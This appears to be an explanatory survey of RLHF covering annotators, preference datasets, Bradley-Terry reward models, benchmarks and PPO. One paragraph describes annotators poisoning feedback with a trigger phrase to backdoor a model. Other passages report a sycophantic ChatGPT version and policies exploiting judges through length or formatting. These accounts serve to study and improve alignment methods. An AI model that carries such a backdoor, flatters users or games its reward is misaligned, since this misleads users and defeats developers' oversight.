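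### Who the annotators are

OpenAI chose its labelers with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote responses to delicate prompts, and OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with those of its researchers. To pass, they needed about 75% agreement and about 6 out of 7 for the written responses. Candidates also said which cultural groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise. The separate group was not screened, yet its members agreed with each other slightly more often, so screening does not seem necessary for consistency. The test favours people who already think like the researchers, which Casper and colleagues identify as a clear selection effect.

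Nineteen of OpenAI's labelers answered a survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Casper and colleagues round the combined Filipino and Bangladeshi share from 44% to "roughly 50%". Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so even 44% is only a rough estimate of that share across the whole team. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, none was over 64, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

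Anthropic recruited only in the United States, after spot checks suggested that Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce produced lower-quality work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a related project, used 324 workers. Of these, 79% were white, close to the census figure of 75.8%, but 66% had a degree, against 32.9% nationally. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks on the model. Similarly, about 20 people produced 80% of the HH-RLHF data at one stage. A survey that counts each worker once therefore poorly represents the people whose judgements are in the data.

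Several studies have found that models moved towards liberal American opinions after training on human feedback. Casper and colleagues consider the cause unclear. Annotators' own views are an obvious possibility, but the instructions and the choice of prompts could have the same effect.

### Where errors come from

Workers rush partly because a fixed payment per task lets them earn more per hour by working faster. Bai and colleagues saw that workers on Mechanical Turk, who were paid per task, finished conversations more quickly than workers on Upwork, who were paid by the hour. Mechanical Turk therefore supplied about 80% of the data, while Upwork made it easier to reward careful conversations.

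Anchoring affects people who see one text by itself. A labeler who reads only the answer with the 1968 error may find it excellent because no better one comes to mind. Fernandes and colleagues suggest showing several varied answers to reduce the problem. Corrections are also open to anchoring, because the editor starts from the model's wording. Late in the project, Anthropic let its Upwork workers edit an answer and recorded the edited version as the winner, though this affected less than 10% of the data from that phase. Labelers can also be biased towards praise. In experiments where people train simulated agents with praise and criticism, they give much more praise, which can teach the agent to avoid the goal. A forced choice between two answers limits this bias because the labeler has to prefer one over the other.

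Ambiguous guidelines cause errors that look like differences of opinion. If the guidelines don't mention the reader's age, one labeler may judge the moon-landing answer as an adult would and another as a child would, and each may do so consistently. A whole team can also make the same mistake. For example, annotators who must pick text that breaks no rule may come to prefer evasive answers, and a high agreement rate would then hide the problem.

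Some errors are deliberate. An annotator could prefer harmful answers whenever a particular phrase appears in the prompt, so that the trained model behaves badly when given that phrase. Open conversations make this easier because the annotator also writes the prompts. Casper and colleagues were unsure whether the attack would work on RLHF, but a similar attack had already worked against instruction tuning with very few poisoned examples. Where 20 people supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average, far more than such an attack on instruction tuning would need.

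Annotators may also ask a chatbot to do the work. In 2023, Casper and colleagues described this as increasingly common among people paid for knowledge work. The developer then gets a model's judgements instead of the human ones it paid for, without knowing which model the annotator used or how they instructed it.

### Pay and psychological harm

Workers in Anthropic's red-teaming project earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations on Mechanical Turk. They could finish at least two sets an hour, for an hourly wage of at least $15 to $19, while workers on Upwork earned $20 an hour. Anthropic used California's minimum wage as its benchmark. *TIME* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling toxic text for OpenAI. In OpenAI's voluntary survey of InstructGPT labelers, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair and the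 other two were neutral, but these labelers were a different group from the workers in Kenya.

The work can also do psychological harm. A survey of content moderators, cited by Fernandes and colleagues, found effects ranging from slight discomfort to lasting injury. Moderators probably see worse material, and more of it, than most people who rank chatbot answers, but some feedback work is similar to moderation, such as labelling toxic text or spending hours provoking a model to produce it. Fernandes and colleagues cite a recommendation that academic researchers submit such projects to an ethics board. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes safety workers' sustained exposure to disturbing material as an unresolved ethical problem.

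### Judgements from language models

AI feedback avoids much of this exposure and most of the cost. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022. Its "constitution" is a list of human-written principles that a model applies in two stages.

The first stage produces demonstrations. Developers give an already helpful model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for ways to shoplift. They then prompt it to criticise its answer against one principle, and prompt it again to rewrite the answer accordingly. For example, the model might point out that its list of methods would help someone steal, then rewrite the answer to decline the request and suggest places that give out free food. The developers can repeat this with other principles, then use the final revisions for ordinary supervised training.

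In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model prompted with one of the principles chooses between them. These preferences replace human harmlessness labels, while the helpfulness labels still come from people. Training then continues as in RLHF, on the combined comparisons. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the results showed that AI feedback could make a model more harmless without making it less helpful, whereas Anthropic's earlier human data had required a trade-off between the two.

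This process still involves people, but fewer of them. Ziems and colleagues object that it moves decisions from annotators to whoever writes the principles and prompts the judging model. They add that sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reflect an individualist, rights-based morality that not all users share. However, a written principle is open to criticism in a way that the intuitions of 20 crowdworkers are not. Casper and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that someone must first make sure the judging model has the right aims. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that a model may be able to give useful feedback only because it was trained earlier on feedback from people.

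Casper and colleagues collected three results from 2022 and 2023 in which models and people disagreed up to 10%, 46% and 22% of the time, depending on the task. These rates should be compared with how often people disagree with each other. Two of OpenAI's labelers disagreed about 27% of the time, so a model that disagrees with people in 22% of cases might be no worse than a second person, if the tasks were equally hard. A rate of 46% would be close to guessing on a two-way choice. All three results come from models that are now several generations old, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to judges in 2026. A disagreement rate also doesn't show whether the errors are random. One model that labels a whole dataset can repeat the same mistake throughout, which is less likely with a thousand annotators who have different habits.

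### Preference datasets in 2025 and 2026

Developers often combine datasets made in different ways. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the parts of RLHFlow, an open mixture for training reward models:

| Part | Samples | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4's scores for four answers per prompt |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | Detailed annotations of branching solutions to reasoning tasks |
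| HH-RLHF, helpfulness only | 115,396 | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
| SHP | 93,301 | Reddit users |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | Annotators' ratings of five qualities |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | Annotators at Peking University |
| Two Distilabel sets | 21,737 | GPT-4 |

GPT-4 supplied the judgements for about 45% of the mixture. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 labelled 564,423 examples to train a small model to recognise when a user has expressed a lasting preference. Some datasets contain no human text. For *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, GPT-4o wrote both sides of 26,621 conversations about education, and the researchers extracted 65,606 preference samples from them.

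Human judgements increasingly come from volunteers and ordinary users. On LMArena, a public website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes a release of about 140,000 of these judgements from April to July 2025. Visitors could vote for either model, call a tie or reject both answers, then continue the conversation with a new pair of models. Unlike hired labelers, these voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they know what they were asking. However, they are not a cross-section of the public. In OpenAssistant, an earlier volunteer project with more than 13,000 contributors, 89.1% of annotators identified as male and the median age was 26, according to Ziems and colleagues.

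Other projects recruit for diversity. Ziems and colleagues describe PRISM, an Oxford project that sought out people from 33 underrepresented countries, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset, with 15,000 participants in five countries. They warn that paid online panels still reach only part of the world.

Users of deployed products are the largest potential source of judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that by January 2024, OpenAI's users in 193 countries could give feedback. Approval and disapproval buttons cost almost nothing per judgement, but in 2025 such data contributed to a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Users also express judgements by complaining in the conversation itself. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes a way to learn mainly from these complaints. It uses WildFeedback, a dataset from real conversations, of which 10,467 show a dissatisfied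 user and 4,378 a satisfied one.

Most users give no feedback, which is easy to misread as disapproval. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 600 of them good, and users mark one good answer in ten with a thumbs-up. Of the 940 unmarked answers, 540 (57%) are good. A reward model that treats unmarked answers as bad would learn from more false negatives than true ones. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a correction and tests it by hiding some of the positive labels in existing datasets according to a simulated user's chance of responding. Real users may be more likely to respond when an answer strongly pleases or annoys them, and how well the correction works will depend on how closely the simulation matches their behaviour.

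## How do judgements become a reward model?

A comparison involves two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a separate score for each answer. Developers usually turn comparisons into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose every answer has a strength, which is a positive number, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. An answer with three times the strength of its rival then wins three times out of four. A neural network can also output negative numbers, so the formula uses $e^r$ for the strength, where *r* is the network's score. For answers *A* and *B* to a prompt *x*,

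$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the middle form. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and large positive numbers approaching 100%. The same formula describes a judge who perceives each score with random error and picks the one that seems higher, if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

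Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to the moon-landing answer that starts "People went to the" and 0.4 to the one that starts "The moon is a satellite". The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 69% of the time.

Training uses maximum likelihood, as in pretraining, but now the aim is to make people's choices probable. With $y_w$ for the answer that won, $y_l$ for the one that lost and φ for the reward model's weights, the loss is

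$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

If the labeler chose "People went to the", the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chose the other answer, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. A training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.31 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring answer and 0.69 if not.

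The preprint by Fernandes and colleagues omits the minus sign from this loss, and minimising the loss as printed would drive the preferred answer's score ever lower. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent form without a leading minus sign, $\log(1 + e^{r_l - r_w})$, in which subtracting the preferred answer's score from the rejected answer's has the same effect.

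Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the predicted probabilities. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 also differ by 0.8, so they imply the same 69%. Training therefore does not set a zero point. If a moon-landing answer scores 1.2 and a recipe scores 0.9, we can't tell which is the better answer to its own prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI set a zero point after training by shifting all scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. Doubling both scores in the example doubles the difference to 1.6 and raises the probability to 83%, so when *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls such rewards "scale-free", this is true only of shifts.

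The model also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If a third answer scores −0.4, the second beats it 69% of the time, and the first must beat it 83% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people's preferences can instead form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. Labelers might prefer an accurate answer to a charming one, the charming one to a short one, and the short one to the accurate one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If each answer wins by the same margin, the best fit gives all three the same score.

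The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to rankings of more than two answers. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. With scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4, the highest-scoring answer comes first with probability 0.61, and the middle one beats the last with probability 0.69. The probability of this full ranking is 0.61 × 0.69, or about 0.42.

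OpenAI split each InstructGPT ranking into pairs. At first it shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each answer appeared in several closely related comparisons. To avoid this, OpenAI trained on all the pairs from each prompt together. This also saved computation, since the model had to process each of nine answers only once to score all 36 pairs.

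### The network behind the score

Most reward models follow the InstructGPT design, a language model with a new last layer that returns a single number. At each position in a text, the network computes a long list of numbers for this layer to use. If *h* is the list at the end of the answer, the reward is

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

where *w* and *b* are new weights. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the network.

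The rest of the network has to be pretrained, because tens of thousands of comparisons are far too few to train it from scratch. Fernandes and colleagues report that developers typically start from the model they want to improve or a smaller one in the same family. Some add a stage of training on existing online feedback, such as votes on Reddit or Stack Overflow. Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that this stage helped models with more than a billion parameters, but that the benefit often shrank as they added more feedback collected for the purpose.

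A reward model's accuracy improves slowly with more data and larger model size. In its 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

The choice of starting model can matter more than its size. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several open language models and found that those based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct judged mathematics better than those based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen's models are themselves strong at mathematics. The experiments also cast doubt on the usual practice of training on the preference data only once to avoid overfitting, since eight of the eighteen best reward models were trained on it twice.

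### Learned metrics for translation

Before chat assistants existed, machine translation researchers built similar networks to evaluate systems. Older metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text written by a person, so a good paraphrase can get a low score. In OpenAI's summarisation project, ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model. For summaries from the model trained on feedback, ROUGE agreed with labelers on only about 50% of comparisons, which is no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with them on 62%.

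BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, are networks trained by regression to predict people's ratings of translations. The loss can be the squared difference between the predicted rating and the human one. If a person gives the mistranslation about Portuguese food 0.7 and the metric returns 0.9, the loss is 0.04. Shifting or rescaling the metric's scores would change the loss, so the ratings fix both the zero point and the scale. Researchers can therefore average the scores across different sentences in a test set, which they could not safely do with scores learned from comparisons alone.

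According to Fernandes and colleagues, learned metrics of this kind agree with human judgements much better than BLEU and ROUGE. Researchers later used some of them to choose among candidate translations, although the metrics were not designed to improve generation. The survey also includes automatic post-editing systems among feedback models. These systems learn from people's corrections and return a corrected translation instead of a number.

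### What comparisons hide

The difference between ratings and comparisons can reverse the order of two answers. With the two types of output that Casper and colleagues describe, A always judged worth 1 and B worth either 10 or 0, the two methods of training would produce different scores:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 1 | 4 |
| Median value | 1 | 0 |
| Comparisons won | 60% | 40% |
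| Score learned from ratings | 1 | 4 |
| Score learned from comparisons, with B set to 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

To find the last row, let *d* be the score of A minus the score of B. The expected loss is

$$-0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d)$$

and it is lowest where σ(*d*) = 0.6, which gives *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of A. The means differ by 3 in favour of B. Collecting more comparisons would only estimate the 0.41 more precisely, and the gap would stay the same if the judge sometimes valued B at 1,000 instead of 10. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons lead to policies with a high median performance, not a high average.

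A score gap therefore measures how predictable the labelers' choice is, which may have little to do with how much better the answer is. Suppose 95% of labelers prefer the version of a moon-landing answer with an obvious typo corrected. The fitted gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If few labelers check dates, changing 1968 to 1969 might win only 60% of comparisons, for a gap of 0.41. A policy trained on these scores would gain about seven times as much reward from fixing the typo as from fixing the date.

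Ratings avoid this problem in principle, but only if people give them consistently. In the example, nothing in the text of a type B answer shows whether the judge would notice its value. If something did, a reward model trained on comparisons could also do better, by giving higher scores to the type B answers whose value the judge would notice.

### Reward models that write an assessment

A single score comes without an explanation, and a network can base it on features such as length or formatting. Some developers therefore use a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of the answers before it gives a score or verdict. They can prompt a general model to do this (known as LLM-as-a-judge) or train a specialised one. Training often uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the final verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise.

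This reward does not depend on the assessment itself. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer sympathises and then lists ways to recover, while the other lectures the user about anxiety. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained with this judge could earn more reward by adding bullet points than by being sympathetic.

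To measure such cases, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference assessment for each pair of answers, based on the human labels. Gemini then identified the main reasons in the reference and checked whether the judge's assessment contained them. The share of correct verdicts that failed this check is the judge's rate of spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the results included these:

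| Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious share of correct verdicts | Correct with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Gemini has an advantage here because it wrote the references and checked the assessments. Written reasoning before the verdict usually lowered the spurious share, as with GPT-5, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than the chat version.

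Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious share rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. They then gave the reward only when the verdict was correct and a second model accepted the reasons. Accuracy reached 76.3% and the spurious share fell to 29.2%. The method needs good reference assessments, which came from Gemini for most of the training data. A judge can lose reward for a valid reason that the reference does not mention. The written reasons also may not be what produced the verdict.

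### Rubrics

A rubric makes the reasons part of the reward. It is a list of criteria, often written for one prompt, and a judge decides whether an answer meets each of them. If $c_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, a simple rubric reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For the moon-landing answer with the wrong year, a rubric might look like this:

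| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that people walked on the moon | 3 | Yes |
| Uses words that a 6 year old knows | 3 | Yes |
| Contains no false facts | 3 | No |
| Is only a few sentences long | 1 | Yes |

The reward is 7/10. A developer who thinks this is too generous can increase the weight on false facts, or give no reward to an answer that contains one.

Earlier versions of the idea include the written rules that Glaese and colleagues used to judge dialogues. Fernandes and colleagues also describe a 2022 study in which Nguyen and colleagues trained a preference model on separate rankings of summaries by topic, length and quality, then combined them into one objective.

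A program can check some of the criteria in a rubric, such as length, but a language model has to judge most of the others and can make the same mistakes as any other judge. Someone also has to decide how much weight each criterion gets, which a labeler does without noticing when choosing between two whole answers. And an answer can meet every criterion in the rubric but still fail in a way its author did not foresee.

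### How developers test reward models

Reward models are difficult to test, as Casper and colleagues explain. Developers train one because they have no exact measure of what people want, so there is usually no correct score to compare it with. They can instead use it to train a policy and ask people to judge the policy's answers, but this is expensive, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm or its settings rather than the reward model. Human approval is also both the training signal and the test, so people may miss the same errors in testing that they missed in training.

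Benchmarks take fewer resources and measure how often a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. RewardBench, from 2024, used pairs of answers, so guessing was right half the time. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished and from real users. It typically shows one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

Malik and colleagues' benchmark covers six areas and uses a different method in each to choose the correct answers. For factuality, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. For precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u", a program checked each answer. For safety, GPT-4o judged answers against rubrics, and people checked every example. The "focus" area tests whether an answer stays on topic. The "ties" area has questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name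 a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, with only small differences among the correct ones.

These are some of the highest scores that they reported in June 2025:

| Area | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
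| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

A specialised model with 8 billion parameters had the best average, although Gemini was much better at mathematics. All four models did worst at checking precise instructions.

Lai and colleagues published newer RewardBench 2 results in February 2026. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 93.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking 93.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 92.0%. However, they had split each example into three pairs and left out the ties, which makes the test easier. A judge that gets each pair right 92% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only 78% of the time. On the two other benchmarks, which record human preferences, scores were lower and closer together, at 73% to 80% on HelpSteer3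 and 60% to 70% on PPE-Preference. Label noise may explain some of the errors there.

Developers can also test a reward model for a particular weakness. In OpenAI's summarisation project, labelers made small edits to improve summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people, revealing a bias towards longer summaries that the overall figure had hidden.

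### Does a good score predict a good policy?

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 largely predicts how well it works in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues took 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B, an open model tuned on demonstrations, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of the chosen answers across seven benchmarks. RewardBench 2 closely resembles best-of-n sampling, since both require the reward model to pick one answer from a fixed set.

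In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a higher RewardBench 2 score made little difference once the reward model was decent. The same team trained Tulu 3 8B with PPO against 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies at about the level of the DPO version.

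Results depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same lineage. Reward models built on Llama's own instruction-tuned version had some of the highest benchmark scores, yet they often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used for PPO also hurt results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

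Two judges with almost identical accuracy can also have opposite effects on the policy they train. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with Qwen3-14B and with RRM-32B as the judge, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across the judges they tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of verdicts that were correct for sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, including several that the team had trained to give better reasons.

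A reward model's size can affect training in ways that its accuracy does not capture. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. The larger model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition but made almost no difference for coding. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably produce better results on ArenaHard, a test in which a model judges answers to difficult user requests.

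Ranking accuracy ignores the size of score differences. A reward model that scores three answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 in the right order is perfectly accurate, although a policy can learn little from such small gaps. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that the result of training depends on the spread of scores across a policy's answers as well as on accuracy. Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out. A wrong ranking of two answers that the policy almost never writes, for example, should do little harm.

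That paper proposes versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by their likely harm to training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. That comparison comes from the benchmark's own developers, and a benchmark for personal preferences may not help a developer who needs one reward model for all users.

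## How does feedback change the generator?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why maximising the reward model's score alone is a bad objective for training a policy. The policy with the highest expected reward gives all its probability to the best-scoring answer, or splits it among answers that tie. Such a model would respond to every request for a bedtime story about rabbits with the same story, even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly. Real training runs stop before that point, but researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where the text became less fluent and less varied.

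RLHF counters the collapse with the KL penalty. If π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy answers prompt *x* with *y*, and π_ref is the same for the reference model, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

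Training averages this over many prompts. The divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were improbable under the reference model. The weight β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence.

### The exact optimum

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

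*Z*(*x*) is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the best policy is π*.

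Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. They add up to 2.79, and dividing by that sum gives the second row of this table:

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
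| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Optimum, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

With β = 1, always giving the third answer would score 2.00 − 1.61 = 0.39, less than the 0.70 for leaving the reference model unchanged. The highest possible score is 1.03.

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each answer's weight and *Z* by the same factor. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no fixed zero point. The reference probabilities matter as much as the rewards. An answer with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of about 13.8β to become as probable as one that the reference model gives almost every time. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its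 reward.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. They argue that RLHF works because it moves the policy towards a sensible target distribution, and that reward maximisation as such contributes little. They note that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades the text, while generative distributional control gets comparable results by approaching a target distribution without maximising reward. They concede that their account doesn't yet explain why, as Bai and colleagues observed, reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. In the three-answer example, the optimum comes close to this pattern, since the gain in reward divided by the square root of the divergence is 1.14 at β = 1 and 1.11 at β = 0.5. This is suggestive, but a training run need not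 pass through the optimum for each β.

In practice nobody can compute *Z*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible answers of 200 tokens. Developers therefore need an algorithm that moves the policy towards the optimum using a manageable number of answers.

### REINFORCE

The oldest such algorithm in common use is REINFORCE, from 1992. It changes the weights in the direction

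$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training step makes that answer more probable in proportion to its score. This update, called REINFORCE, uses the same gradient of the answer's log-probability as instruction tuning, except that the answer comes from the policy and the reward multiplies the step. If the only rewards are 1 and 0, REINFORCE amounts to imitating approved answers, provided that the policy keeps generating new ones. The reward can come from anything that returns a number, since the update doesn't differentiate it. Fernandes and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation model on signals from users' search queries, without a reward model.

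Sampling makes these steps noisy. In the three-answer example, the policy starts with an expected reward of 0.70. If it draws the second answer, with a reward of 1, plain REINFORCE raises that answer's probability by a fair amount, although the answer is only slightly better than average. To reduce the noise, algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the reward. With a baseline of 0.70, the three answers count as −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, so drawing the first answer now lowers its probability. A baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the average direction unchanged and can remove much of the noise. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage, and later algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

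### One update of PPO

PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, estimates the baseline with a value network and limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. The program records the probability of every token it chose.
2. The reward model reads each prompt with its complete answer and returns one score. Its weights stay fixed throughout this stage.
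3. The reference model, also fixed, reads the same tokens and returns its own probability for each. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gave it 0.20, the program subtracts β log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41β, from the reward at that token.
4. The value network predicts, at every token, the reward still to come. The program compares these predictions with the actual outcome to get each token's advantage.
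5. The program adjusts the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It also adjusts the value network to make its predictions more accurate.

In the earlier moon-landing example, the value network predicted 1.2 partway through an answer that finally scored 1.8. If the KL penalties on the remaining tokens add up to 0.1, the rest of the answer has earned 1.7, for an advantage of 0.5. (Implementations usually blend in the predictions at later tokens, which reduces the noise further.)

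Writing answers is slow, so PPO makes several weight changes with each batch. After the first change, the answers no longer come from quite the same policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where *A* is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising it above 0.36 brings no further gain. With a negative advantage, lowering it below 0.24 brings none either. This clipping restrains the policy relative to its own recent version. The KL penalty restrains it relative to the reference model, which stays the same for the whole run.

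PPO requires a lot of memory because it uses four networks. For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and the reference model each had 175 billion parameters. According to Raheja and Pochhi, practitioners also know PPO to be unstable and sensitive to its settings.

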